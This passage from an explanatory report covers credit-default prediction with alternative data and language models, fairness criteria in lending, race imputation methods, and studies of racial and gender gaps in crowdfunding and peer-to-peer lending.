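They also argue that lenders put too much trust in the usual signs of a good borrower, such as home ownership. Among borrowers who defaulted, 51% owned a home, compared with 46% of those who repaid. People with a house and a long credit history can normally borrow from a bank, so those who came to Prosper may have been turned down by banks. Credit scores were more useful, as 24% of defaulters had scores below 600, compared with 13% of those who repaid.

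Because the model gave these marks less weight, it also favoured people who lacked them. When the budget covered at least about 15% of the loans, its picks had lower average credit scores, fewer homeowners and shorter credit histories than the crowd's. The model could therefore benefit both investors and borrowers with few other options, although it also produced gaps by occupation and neighbourhood. All of these borrowers had received a loan, so the result shows that the model would rank low-score borrowers higher, but not how many of the 226,775 rejected requests a lender should have funded.

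### Education, websites and words

Iyer and colleagues' model improved only slightly, from 0.710 to 0.714, when they added details that banks don't normally use, such as whether the borrower posted a photograph, how many words were misspelled and how many friends had endorsed the request. The highest interest rate the borrower would accept accounted for most of that gain. A borrower who can get money elsewhere can set a low maximum rate and risk going unfunded, so a low maximum is a believable sign of a good borrower.

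Other data can add much more, especially where the lender knows little. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg and three colleagues studied customers of a German online furniture shop who could pay after delivery. They used the customers' "digital footprint", the traces people leave by visiting a website, such as their device type, their email provider and whether they mistyped their email address. The footprint alone had an AUC of 0.696, against 0.683 for the credit bureau's score. The two together reached 0.736, so much of the footprint's information was missing from the bureau's score. These debts were small, and the gain may not carry over to a three-year loan.

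Some lenders also use education and work history. Marco Di Maggio, Dimuthu Ratnadiwakara and Don Carmichael studied one such lender in *Invisible Primes* (2022) and found that the borrowers who gained most from its model had low credit scores and short credit histories, but were unlikely to default. In the JevRisk tests on LendingClub loans, adding a language model's judgment of the borrower's occupation raised the AUC only from 0.644 to 0.651, a gain within the margin of error.

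The wording of a loan application can also help predict default. Oded Netzer, Alain Lemaire and Michal Herzenstein found in *When Words Sweat* (2019) that Prosper borrowers who went on to default were more likely to mention God, family and hardship, and to plead for help. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Kriebel and Stitz in which even short loan descriptions significantly improved default prediction. Lenders may not be able to rely on wording for long, since borrowers can change it much more easily than their income, and anyone can now have a language model write the application. The description field in LendingClub's public data is empty from 2014 on.

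### Language models as loan officers

Researchers have also given language models the whole application and asked whether the borrower will repay. In an early attempt, *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Zonghao Yang, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, on 10,000 LendingClub loans, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. When told to act as the borrower, GPT-3.5 predicted that only 1.7% of the loans would default, but 12.3% did. Its AUC was 0.505, about the same as guessing. When told to act as a credit expert, it predicted that 36% would default, and its AUC was 0.546. The best prompt, which asked for a discussion among several experts and included a conventional machine-learning model's prediction, raised the AUC to 0.627. An XGBoost model reached 0.643 on its own.

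AlMarri and colleagues compared three small open language models with boosted trees on about 396,000 LendingClub loans. The trees scored 0.73 and the language models 0.61 to 0.67, although both kinds of model had LendingClub's own grade and interest rate among their inputs. The language models' explanations often did not match the inputs that drove their predictions, so a lender could not safely pass those explanations on to a rejected applicant.

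Newer systems come closer. *LendNova* (2026) reports that a language model reading raw credit records had an AUC 3.63% lower than an industry model's, while avoiding much of the data preparation. JevRisk first uses ordinary code to check for eight warning signs, such as five or more accounts opened in the past year. Then Jev, a language model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, reads the applicant's file. One such file might describe a pastry cook who earns $33,113, has been in the job for less than a year and wants $10,000 for a small business. Jev gives one probability that the applicant's occupation makes trouble repaying likely and another that their recent search for credit does, and JevRisk multiplies the two.

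JevRisk reached an AUC of 0.651 on the 2015 loans without training on any repayment records. Logistic regression did about as well after training on 3,000 loans, and reached 0.681 with the full training set. Scoring all 546,018 loans in the data with JevRisk would cost about $31. The approach could suit a new lender with few past loans, while an established lender would do better to train a model on its own records. JevRisk's AUC may be slightly inflated, because these loans and their outcomes have been public for years and Jev's training data could have included some of them.

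Yang and colleagues left the applicant's gender out of the file, but they did not test whether the scores were biased by gender, age or ethnicity. They warn that the question about occupation in particular could act as a proxy for these traits.

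## What does it mean for a prediction to be biased against a group?

To check a model such as JevRisk for bias, we first have to decide what counts as bias. Researchers use several definitions, and a model can be fair under one and unfair under another.

Groups A and B each contain 100 people applying for the same loan. The lender has an accurate repayment probability for every applicant, so 17 of 20 people with a probability of 0.85 would repay.

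| Repayment probability | Applicants in A | Would repay | Applicants in B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 57 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 84 | 100 | 66 |

The lender approves everyone above 0.8 and ignores group membership. It therefore approves 80 people in A and 40 in B.

### Five ways to compare the groups

Statistical parity means equal approval rates, or P(approved | A) = P(approved | B), where P(approved | A) is the share of group A that the lender approves. In the example the rates are 80% and 40%, so the lender does not meet this standard. The adverse impact ratio is P(approved | B) / P(approved | A), which here is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and a ratio of 1 means parity. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) says that this ratio is the most common measure of fairness in algorithmic lending,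 but that a low ratio may just reflect differences in creditworthiness.

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, so P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B). The lender approves 74 of the 84 people who would repay in A (88%) and 36 of the 66 in B (55%). Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Here those rates are 6 of 16 in A (38%) and 4 of 34 in B (12%). Because of the selective labels problem, a real lender can't calculate these rates directly.

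As a fairness criterion, calibration requires that P(would repay | score *s*, A) = P(would repay | score *s*, B) = *s* for every score. The example meets this criterion by construction, since 95% of the people scored 0.95 in each group would repay.

A simpler comparison uses only the loans the lender made. Six of A's 80 borrowers default (7.5%), and 4 of B's 40 borrowers default (10%).

### Averages and cut-offs

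The riskiest borrower the lender approved has a repayment probability of 0.85 in both groups, so the lender was not more lenient with B. The average default rates differ because three-quarters of A's borrowers are in the safest band, compared with half of B's. Someone who saw only those rates might wrongly conclude that the lender had approved people in B whom it would have refused in A. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because the average depends on all approved borrowers, including those well above the margin set by the cut-off.

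The same problem can hide real discrimination. Suppose the lender turns away ten of B's twenty applicants at 0.85 solely because of their group. B now has 30 borrowers, of whom on average 2.5 default, or 8.3%. This is still above A's 7.5%, so comparing default rates would suggest that the lender favoured B.

### Why the criteria conflict

To reach statistical parity at 80%, the lender would have to approve 40 more people in B, all with a repayment probability of 0.5. Half of them would default, raising B's default rate from 10% to 30%. To reach equal opportunity, it would have to approve about 44 more people instead of 40. B's approval rate would then be 84%, higher than A's, and the lender would be approving 77% of the people in B who would default, compared with 38% in A.

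The lender could also satisfy equalized odds. One way to do so with few defaults is to approve 50 of A's 60 safest applicants, chosen by lottery, and none of A's applicants at 0.85, while approving B's top 40 and two or three of B's applicants at 0.5. The lender would then approve about 57% of would-be repayers and 16% of would-be defaulters in each group. But it would make 93 loans instead of 120, and it would refuse people in A who are much safer than some it accepts in B.

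Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They considered scores instead of approvals and set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated, the average score of people who would repay must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who would default.

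If scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who would repay. If repayers also have the same average score *y* in both groups, and defaulters the same average score *x*, then 84*y* + 16*x* = 84 for A and 66*y* + 34*x* = 66 for B. These rearrange to *x* = 5.25(1 − *y*) and *x* = 1.94(1 − *y*). Both can be true only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, meaning the model predicts every outcome perfectly. If the two groups had the same repayment rate, the equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear. In the example, repayers' scores average 0.88 in A and 0.72 in B, and defaulters' scores average 0.65 and 0.54.

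Alexandra Chouldechova derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in 2017. If *p* is a group's repayment rate, *d* the default rate among those approved and *t* the approval rate among would-be repayers, then the approval rate among would-be defaulters must equal *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *t*. For A, this is 5.25 × 0.081 × 0.881, or 38%. Two groups with the same *d* and *t* but different *p* must therefore have different approval rates among would-be defaulters, unless nobody approved defaults. More accurate predictions reduce the conflict, but as long as repayment rates differ and predictions contain errors, a lender has to choose which of these rates to equalize.

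### Prejudice, guesswork and profit

The criteria measure gaps without explaining them. Economists distinguish two motives for treating groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, a concept Gary Becker developed in 1957, a lender dislikes dealing with a group and gives up profit to avoid it. In statistical discrimination, the lender has no such dislike but uses group membership to help estimate risk.

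Suppose the lender had no individual scores and knew only that 84% of A and 66% of B would repay. With the same cut-off of 0.8, it would approve all of A and none of B. The lender's beliefs would be accurate and it would bear no malice, yet it would reject 40 people in B whose repayment probability is 0.85 or more and lend to 20 people in A whose probability is 0.5. A lender's beliefs about groups can also be wrong, and then it harms the group and loses money.

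A model that predicts crowdfunding success can reproduce backers' prejudice against a group. Calibration and equal opportunity can't reveal this, because both judge predictions against whether projects were funded, and prejudice may have affected that outcome.

Becker also proposed a way to detect discrimination through profit. A lender that dislikes a group will lend to its members only for extra compensation, so loans to that group should earn more. If a lender prices every loan accurately, profits should be about equal across groups. On the simple one-year loan described earlier, the break-even interest rate is 5.3% for borrowers with a 0.95 probability of repaying and 17.6% for those with a 0.85 probability. A lender charging these rates earns zero on average in both groups, even though B's borrowers default more often, so inframarginality doesn't distort the comparison. If the lender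 added five percentage points to every B borrower's rate, it would earn about 4.5% on B and still nothing on A.

The test depends on several assumptions:

- Prices must follow individual risk. A lender that charged everyone 15% would earn 6.4% on A and 3.5% on B while treating all its borrowers alike.
- The lender must be risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average returns. Many lenders want extra profit on riskier loans, which would make the riskier group more profitable without any prejudice. Coots and colleagues therefore compared the lender's target returns for each group before interpreting the profit gaps in their audit of a fintech platform.
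- The market must be competitive. Otherwise a lender can charge more to people who have few alternatives or don't compare offers. Coots and colleagues argue that profits from this kind of pricing are the sort of discrimination the test should catch.
- Borrowers' shopping habits must not differ much between groups. If members of one group accept only bargains, their loans will earn less even when the initial offers were fair.

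The test also misses discrimination in approvals. If the lender refused half of B's 40 good applicants at random, the loans to the other half would be just as profitable, but the adverse impact ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The test doesn't catch accurate statistical discrimination either, because a lender that used race to price loans correctly would earn the same on each group.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias treat it as a departure from profit maximisation, and so protect the decision-maker's interests instead of the disadvantaged group's. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. For B's applicants, that would mean finding out how a refusal affects them and whether a loan at 18% leaves them better off. These questions are harder than whether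 the loan was profitable, and repayment records alone aren't enough to answer them.

### The case for each criterion

The case for calibration is strongest when a prediction sets a price, because a group whose risk the model overestimates pays too much interest. But calibration alone is a weak safeguard. Giving every applicant in B a score of 0.66 would be calibrated, since 66% of them would repay, but it would shut out the whole group.

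Hellman (2020) accepts in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal accuracy makes a score mean the same for each group, but argues that this concerns what a lender should believe about an applicant, while fairness concerns how the lender acts. She proposes comparing the ratio of the two kinds of mistake across groups, and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. In the example, the lender refuses 1.7 applicants who would have repaid for every approved applicant who defaults in group A, and 7.5 in group B.

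The argument for equal opportunity is based on merit, because people who would repay have done nothing to deserve a lower chance of a loan. The gap in the example arises because 30 of B's 66 repayers look identical, on the lender's information, to people who would default. A lower cut-off for B would help those 30 only by also approving 30 people who would default. Better information could distinguish the repayers from the defaulters, which would help the lender too. Equalized odds has the advantage of revealing this kind of indiscriminate lending, because it also compares the groups' approval rates among people who would default.

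Supporters of statistical parity can argue that the other criteria take existing differences in risk as given. If earlier lenders refused B's parents mortgages, B's families have less wealth, and a broken-down car is more likely to make them miss a payment. Their higher risk would be real but caused by an injustice, and lenders using an accurate model would add to the harm by refusing them more often and charging them more interest. On this view, society owes B equal approval rates. Parity is also easier to check because it doesn't require knowing who would have repaid.

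One objection is that loans have to be repaid. Of the 40 extra loans needed for parity, 20 would default, which could damage the borrowers' credit records and leave them worse off than if they had been refused. Another is that the cost would fall on the lender or investors who serve B, who may have had no part in the original injustice. A grant, a public guarantee or cheaper credit would deal with both problems more directly. Past injustice is therefore a stronger reason to think B is owed something than to think B is owed loans on ordinary terms.

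The case for equal exposure on a platform like Kickstarter is stronger than the case for equal approval of loans, because showing a creator's project to more visitors doesn't put her in debt, and her low predicted chance of success may reflect the crowd's prejudice. Backers still lose, though, if the projects they find are worse.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

All these measures except the profit on a single loan depend on knowing each person's group. US law generally bars lenders from collecting race for loans other than mortgages, so researchers and regulators often have to guess it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a surname with an address. The probability that someone with surname *s* in area *g* belongs to race *r* is

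P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*′),

where the sum runs over all racial groups. The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are White, and a ZIP code is home to 16 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 White Americans. Someone with that name in that ZIP code has an 80% probability of being Black, since 0.5 × 16 / (0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.8.

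An analyst can assign each person to their most likely group, assign only people whose probability is above some threshold, or use the probabilities as weights. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race, which is false when relatives live near one another.

BISG is least reliable for Black borrowers, the group US lending researchers most need it to identify. Black and White Americans share many surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) compared BISG with the race that borrowers reported in the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave government-guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. For Black borrowers, BISG made more than twice as many errors as correct identifications.

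These errors change the size of measured gaps. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when labels are wrong, each group's estimate becomes a mixture of several groups' true outcomes. Suppose software puts 20 randomly chosen members of A into B and 20 of B into A. The approval rate is then 72% for the group labelled A and 48% for the group labelled B. The measured gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, although 80% of the labels are right.

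Errors related to income can instead widen the measured gap. Suppose the 20 people wrongly labelled A are all approved applicants from B, perhaps because they live in richer neighbourhoods, and the 20 wrongly labelled B are all refused applicants from A. The measured approval rates are then 100% for A and 20% for B, a gap of 80 points, twice the true gap.

Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG, the regulator's formula, understated the racial gap in approvals on Lendio, an online marketplace for small-business loans. They matched about 12,000 applicants to LinkedIn photographs and used a model trained on faces to classify the applicants as Black or not. The approval gap was 2.3 percentage points by photograph and 1.3 points by BISG. The researchers suggest that lenders have learned to favour applicants whom BISG rates as likely to be Black, whatever their actual race. However, misclassification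 would also shrink the measured gap by mixing Black and non-Black applicants, so the figures don't prove that lenders do this deliberately.

No method of imputing race is best for every purpose. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) tested seven methods on 267,212 PPP loans with self-reported race, measuring racial gaps in how often borrowers got their loan from a fintech lender. A version of BISG that adds first names was the best at classifying individuals overall, but it overstated the Hispanic–White gap by more than 40% and reversed the direction of the Black–Hispanic gap. NamePrism, a machine-learning classifier that uses only names, understated the Hispanic–White gap by about 30%. It also put the share of Black borrowers at 3%, when the true figure was 24%.

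McCartan, Imai and colleagues (2023) developed a correction called BIRDiE, whose estimates came within a few percentage points of the true gaps between White, Black and Hispanic borrowers. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location. It did worse for Asian borrowers, probably because their surnames also indicate which country their families came from, and incomes differ widely between those groups.

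Researchers can sometimes use self-reported race instead of predicting it. Chernenko and Scharfstein (2021), in *Racial Disparities in the Paycheck Protection Program*, linked Florida restaurant owners to voter registrations, in which people state their own race. They warn that errors in predicted race can make a racial gap look larger or smaller than it is. According to Coots and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Chernenko and Scharfstein suggests that measured racial gaps may be far too small. Self-reported data can be incomplete, however, as 83% of Paycheck Protection Program borrowers gave no race or ethnicity.

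Labels inferred from photographs reflect how others perceive a person, which may differ from how that person identifies. Perceived race may be the better measure for studying whether backers discriminate against a creator whose face is on the campaign page. Analysts usually infer gender from first names, or from photographs, as Zhang and colleagues did on GoFundMe.

If a dataset has no names, researchers can use occupation or place of residence to estimate gender or race. The Prosper listings that Fu and colleagues studied include occupation and residence, and the researchers call their evidence of bias by gender and race only "suggestive". Suppose women hold 90% of the jobs in one set of occupations and 10% in another. Even if occupation had no effect of its own, comparing the two sets would show only 80% of the true gap between women and men. But occupation affects pay and job security,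 and therefore repayment, so part of any measured gap would come from differences between jobs.

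## Do crowds fund people differently by race and gender?

On Kickstarter, GoFundMe and Prosper in its early years, funders could usually see a name or a face. Researchers have two ways to test whether this affected funding decisions. They can compare real campaigns that look alike except for the person behind them, but they risk overlooking some other difference. They can also run an experiment that shows randomly assigned groups the same campaign with a different person on the page. This removes that risk but seldom involves real money.

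### The same project with a different founder

In *The Colorblind Crowd*, Younkin and Kuppuswamy (2018) analyzed 7,617 Kickstarter projects and ran an experiment. On Kickstarter, African American men were significantly less likely to receive funding than similar White founders. In the experiment, people rated identical projects as lower in quality when they believed the founder was a Black man.

Younkin and Kuppuswamy conclude from the ratings that people unconsciously assumed a Black founder's project would be worse. Participants did not seem to dislike supporting Black founders, as taste-based discrimination would require, and they did not consciously think them less able, as statistical discrimination would. The unconscious assumption works much like a mistaken belief about a group, so better information should reduce it.

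In two further experiments, the bias was smaller when founders had endorsements from third parties, such as awards, when there was evidence that African American founders had succeeded before, and when the founder's race was hidden. Endorsements still leave founders on unequal terms, since a Black founder needs an award to get closer to the rating a White founder receives without one.

The same two researchers then studied prices. Northeastern University's *Racial bias matters on crowdfunding sites like Indiegogo, Kickstarter, and GoFundMe* describes an experiment with 326 Americans and a real Kickstarter product, a wooden tray that holds keys and charges a phone. People who saw a White founder on the page recommended a price of $29.11 on average, and those who saw a Black founder recommended $22.99, or 21% less. A third group, whose page also described the founder as Black in the text, recommended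 $25.21. A founder who sold 300 trays at $22.99 instead of $29.11 would take in $1,836 less.

The price gap disappeared when the page gave the cost of the materials and the time needed to make each tray. People had apparently assumed that a Black founder spent less on both. Across all three experiments, which covered five projects and more than 2,400 people, participants also assumed that Black founders were selling to poorer customers, according to the Lazaridis Institute's *Do Consumers' Racial Biases Affect the Bottom Line of Founders*. The discount appeared mainly when the product was novel or its category was diverse. Nobody in the tray experiment had to buy the tray, so the discount could be larger or smaller among real backers.

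### Kickstarter when fear of migration is high

Bai and colleagues studied whether the racial gap on Kickstarter changes with the political climate, using 150,282 American projects from 2009 to 2021. They measured the climate with a "Migration Fear Index", the share of newspaper articles in each quarter that contain both a migration word, such as "refugee", and a fear word, such as "panic". They used the software NamePrism to estimate each creator's ethnicity from their name, and counted Black, Hispanic and Asian creators as minorities.

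When the index was below its median, minority creators' success rate was 4.4 percentage points lower than that of White creators with comparable projects. When the index was in its top quarter, the gap was 9.2 points. The average success rate for all projects was 48.8%. White creators' success hardly changed with the index, so the gap widened because minority creators did worse. The groups also differed from one another:

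| Creators | Success rate compared with White creators, at baseline | Further change when the index rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4 points lower | 1.4 points lower |
| Hispanic | 4.5 points lower | 2.4 points lower |
| Asian | Slightly higher | 1.5 points lower |

Hispanic creators lost the most in tense periods, probably because much of the political rhetoric was about Hispanic migration. Asian creators usually did slightly better than White creators, but Chinese creators did badly during the wave of anti-Asian hostility in the pandemic.

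Losing a few backers can decide whether a campaign succeeds, because the average pledge varies little and success depends mostly on how many people pledge. If a campaign that would have drawn 25 backers in a calm quarter draws only 15 in a tense one, it drops from a group in which 86% of projects succeed to one in which 58% do. Losing those ten backers may not lower its chances by the full 28 percentage points, though, because projects with few backers also differ from popular ones in other ways.

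To reach 20 backers, most creators need support from strangers. Among projects with 10 to 15 backers, only 28% of the backers whose location Kickstarter reported lived within 50 miles of the creator. In data from 2009 to 2012, about 94% of backers were White. Bai and colleagues conclude that distant White backers must account for much of the lost support. They expected backers to withdraw more in conservative places, but the distribution of backers across cities was nearly the same in calm and tense periods. The gap widened for creators in both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning counties.

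### Were the projects worse?

The gap could also have widened because minority creators posted weaker projects in tense periods. To test this, Bai and colleagues scored the quality of 116,590 projects from 2013 onwards in two ways, both based on text without names or pictures. One score was the success prediction described earlier, from a model trained on projects from 2009 to 2012. The other was ChatGPT's rating of each description from 1 to 5. Both scores predicted success well. Among projects with similar scores, the extra loss for minority creators was only about a fifth smaller, at 1.4 points instead of 1.7 for each standard deviation of the index.

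The first score is flawed because its model was trained on whether the crowd funded each project. Suppose backers in 2009 to 2012 funded 50% of folk albums but only 40% of equally good salsa albums because they were prejudiced against the musicians who make salsa. The model would learn to give salsa albums lower scores. A researcher who compared albums with the same score would then mistake the prejudice for a difference in quality and measure a smaller gap. This flaw could hide part of a real bias, but it couldn't create the gap that Bai and colleagues found. ChatGPT's ratings don't have this flaw, but they partly reward long, detailed descriptions, which may not indicate a good project.

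Two other comparisons support the result. The first covers 14,722 creators who launched at least two projects. Minority creators' success fell by 1.7 points relative to White creators for each standard deviation of the index. Lasting differences in talent or wealth can't explain the drop, because the comparison is between projects by the same person. For the second, the researchers matched similar first projects by minority creators from calm and tense periods between 2015 and 2017. Success was 1.6 points lower for each standard deviation of the index, and similar White creators had no such drop.

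The evidence that the gap widened is therefore stronger than the evidence about its usual size. The 4.4-point gap could partly reflect differences that stay the same over time, such as how many friends a creator can ask for money. The ethnicity estimates also contain errors, particularly for Black creators. NamePrism identified only 1.1% of the creators as Black, and it missed most Black borrowers in the pandemic loan data described earlier. These errors would tend to shrink the measured gap, although creators with distinctively Black names may face more bias than other Black creators. Bai and colleagues found similar results for about 73,000 projects using ethnicity estimated from photographs.

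### Photographs on Prosper

On Prosper, researchers can see both whom the crowd funded and who repaid. Pope and Sydnor's *What's in a Picture* (2011) used 110,333 loan requests from June 2006 to May 2007, when lenders still set interest rates by auction. Research assistants recorded the apparent race, gender and age of the people in the photographs in the requests, without seeing the loan terms.

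Loan requests with a Black person in the photograph were about 5 percentage points less likely to receive funding than those with a White person. Credit grades, debts and other financial details explained about half of this gap. The remaining 2.4 to 3.2 points are large relative to the overall funding rate of 9.3%. Black borrowers who received a loan also paid 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more interest than White borrowers with similar finances.

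The photographs affected other groups too:

| Person in the photograph | Compared with | Chance of funding | Chance of default, if funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 2.4 to 3.2 points lower | 36% higher |
| Woman | Man | 0.4 to 1.1 points higher | 14% higher |
| Over 60 | Aged 35 to 60 | 1.1 to 2.3 points lower | About the same |
| With signs of military service | Without | 1.4 to 2.5 points higher | 49% higher |

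The ranges come from two statistical methods. Most of the differences in default could be due to chance, but the difference for Black borrowers is statistically significant.

The higher default rate complicates the finding of discrimination. Pope and Sydnor estimate that loans to Black borrowers returned 7.3 to 8.6 percentage points less over three years than loans to White borrowers with similar credit profiles. By the profit test described earlier, taste-based discrimination should have made loans to Black borrowers more profitable than others, and accurate statistical discrimination should have made them equally profitable.

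The break-even calculation from the earlier section shows the size of the mispricing. If a White borrower has a 15% risk of default, a Black borrower with the same credit profile and a 36% higher risk has about a 20% risk. A lender would need nearly three percentage points more interest to break even on the loan to the Black borrower, but the crowd charged less than one point more.

Pope and Sydnor consider two explanations. Lenders may have accepted lower profits to lend to Black borrowers, which would be taste-based discrimination in favour of those borrowers. The researchers think it more likely that lenders knew Black borrowers defaulted more often but underestimated the difference. They stress that skin colour does not cause default, and suggest that the extra risk reflects differences lenders couldn't see, such as education, income and help from family.

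A third possibility is that Prosper's auctions underpriced high-risk loans in general, as Fu and colleagues found. This could have lowered returns on loans to Black borrowers without any racial motive.

Under any of these explanations, two people with the same finances had different chances of getting a loan because of their photographs. A Black borrower who would have repaid was worse off because lenders associated her with others who would not have. The low returns suggest that lenders as a group did not profit from treating Black borrowers differently, and may have undercharged those they funded.

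Pope and Sydnor's return estimates assume that borrowers who were up to date would keep paying, but their repayment data end in December 2007, when the loans were 7 to 19 months old. McAlvanah, in *Discussion of What's in a Picture*, a presentation for the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that borrowers choose whether to post a photograph. Only 46% of requests had one, and people who post one may differ from those who don't. Pope and Sydnor also made the comparison using only borrowers who posted photographs, and found a similar funding gap in relative terms.

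Requests without a photograph were about three percentage points less likely to be funded, nearly the same penalty as for requests with a photograph of a Black person. Black borrowers therefore couldn't avoid the penalty by leaving out a photograph. Hiding race, one of the remedies in the Kickstarter experiments, may work better if a platform removes everyone's photographs.

### Beauty, trust and the lender's own race

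*Love & Loans* (Ravina, 2012) also studied Prosper and found a similar racial pattern, with larger gaps in interest rates. Black borrowers were 2.7 percentage points less likely to get a loan than similar White borrowers and paid about 1.5 to 1.8 points more interest. They also defaulted more, and the internal rate of return on their loans was 13 points lower.

The two studies disagree about when loans to Black borrowers began to do worse. In Ravina's data, Black borrowers repaid better than average at first and much worse once the financial crisis took hold, which suggests that the recession partly surprised lenders. But Pope and Sydnor found lower returns on loans to Black borrowers within four months of lending, in data that end as the recession began. The recession may have widened the gap, but it can't explain all of it.

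Ravina also had data on the lenders. Black borrowers with a larger share of Black lenders were more likely to get a loan, paid lower rates and defaulted less, perhaps because those lenders were better at judging them. Lenders on an Indian platform have likewise favoured borrowers of their own religion. In Ravina's data, Black borrowers with more lenders from areas with strong racial prejudice paid higher rates but were less likely to default. Taste-based discrimination predicts this pattern, so a market can contain prejudiced lenders even when loans to the disadvantaged group earn less on average.

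Ravina found that lenders also favoured attractive borrowers, who were 1.6 percentage points more likely to get a loan and paid about 0.3 to 0.65 points less interest than average-looking borrowers. Attractive borrowers defaulted just as often, so lenders who favoured them earned less interest without reducing their risk.

In *Trust and Credit*, Duarte, Siegel and Young (2012) had 25 online workers rate how trustworthy the people in each photograph looked. Borrowers who looked trustworthy were more likely to receive funding and defaulted less often, so some impressions do contain useful information. In an earlier draft based on 6,821 requests and 3,291 loans, they estimated that a trustworthy-looking borrower could offer 1.8 percentage points less interest and have the same chance of funding as someone who looked less trustworthy.

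The two studies differ on which impression matters. Duarte and colleagues found no effect of beauty on funding after accounting for perceived trustworthiness, while Ravina found no effect of perceived trustworthiness after accounting for how creditworthy the person looked. These ratings overlap because people tend to trust attractive faces, so the result depends on which ratings researchers include and how they measure them. The studies also used different samples and periods.

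### Where women do better

In the raw figures, women on Prosper were less likely than men to receive funding because they had lower credit scores on average. After Pope and Sydnor accounted for this, women were slightly more likely to receive funding, and single women paid 0.4 percentage points less interest than single men. Similarly, *A cross-sectional study of social inequities in medical crowdfunding campaigns* (Kenworthy, Dong and colleagues, 2019) cites Jason Greenberg and Ethan Mollick's finding that women were under-represented on reward platforms and received less money, but would be expected to outperform men if everything else were equal.

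The raw and adjusted results measure different things. A woman who asks for $5,000 and gets it has succeeded, but she has raised less than a man who asks for $10,000 and gets it. The adjusted comparison suggests that backers don't penalize women for their gender, but it doesn't explain why women asked for less or why fewer of them launched campaigns.

Women may have an advantage in reward campaigns, particularly with female backers, according to emerging evidence reported in an abstract from Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of trials. Kiva's lenders also tend to favour women.

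Equity crowdfunding is less favourable to women. On American equity platforms in recent years, companies led by women have raised about a third less on average than those led by men, and companies led by minority founders about a quarter less than those led by White founders. Yet all these groups have reached their minimum goals at nearly the same rate, partly because women and minority founders set lower goals. The gaps would therefore be large in a model's predictions of the amount raised, but almost absent in predictions of whether a campaign reaches its goal.

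These differences could arise without discrimination by investors, since the companies also differ in size and the founders in experience. To isolate the effect of gender, Sofia Bapna and Martin Ganco (2021) ran a field experiment that varied the founder's gender. They found that female investors were more interested in companies founded by women. If investors prefer founders of their own gender, women will raise less on a platform where most investors are men.

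### Medical fundraising

Racial gaps in medical fundraising on GoFundMe are harder to explain by beliefs about competence or default, because donors don't have to judge whether a product is good or a loan is safe. Donors may still trust or sympathise with some patients more than others.

Kenworthy and colleagues randomly sampled 637 American campaigns from a list of about 166,000 medical campaigns on GoFundMe. Three people from different racial backgrounds judged each recipient's race from the campaign page. Black people made up 8.5% of recipients whose race was clear, compared with 12.7% of the US population. Black women were the most underrepresented, with 19 recipients where the researchers expected 38. Yet Black Americans are more likely to lack insurance and have more medical debt, so more of them might be expected to need help.

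Black recipients received about $22 less per donation than White recipients, in a sample where the average donation was $84. But only 52 recipients were Black, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from $2 to $42. Recipients who weren't White also received significantly fewer donations. Kenworthy and colleagues did not measure how much money the recipients' friends and relatives had, so the study can't separate prejudice from differences in wealth. Most campaigns did badly whoever they were for, and only 9.2% reached their goal.

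The gender gap among recipients was small. Men and women were about equally common, and the average donation they received did not differ significantly, though women received slightly fewer donations. About 80% of the people who raised money for someone else were women.

*Can the Black Lives Matter Movement Reduce Racial Disparities* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2023) gives a firmer estimate of the racial gap, using a much larger sample of about 390,000 American medical campaigns on GoFundMe that began between January 2019 and March 2021. The researchers used face-recognition software to identify campaigns with at least one Black face in the photograph. Before 2020, campaigns for Black patients raised about 20% less, even after accounting for the goal and the text. Across the whole period, the average donation was $70 for Black patients and $82 for others. This $12 difference is smaller than Kenworthy's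 estimate but well within its margin of error.

### When the news brings more support

Liu and colleagues also measured how donations changed after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020 and protests spread across the country. They compared the daily number of donations to campaigns for Black patients and other patients before and after 28 May. Donations to Black patients rose by about 0.4 a day, or 10%, relative to the others. In the first five weeks, the gain was about one donation a day. Donations to other patients did not fall.

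Software that estimated donors' race from their names attributed 95% of the extra donations to people who weren't Black. The average donation size didn't change. A 10% increase in the number of donations would therefore close somewhat less than half of a 20% gap, which roughly fits the paper's main finding that the gap fell from 20% to 10%.

That headline figure is less certain than the daily estimates, though, because the gap had already begun to narrow among campaigns launched in early 2020, before the protests. Some of those campaigns were still collecting money in June, which could explain the narrowing, but the pandemic could also have changed who gave and to whom. The daily data make it easier to separate the two effects because they show a sudden change at the end of May, which faded within about twelve weeks.

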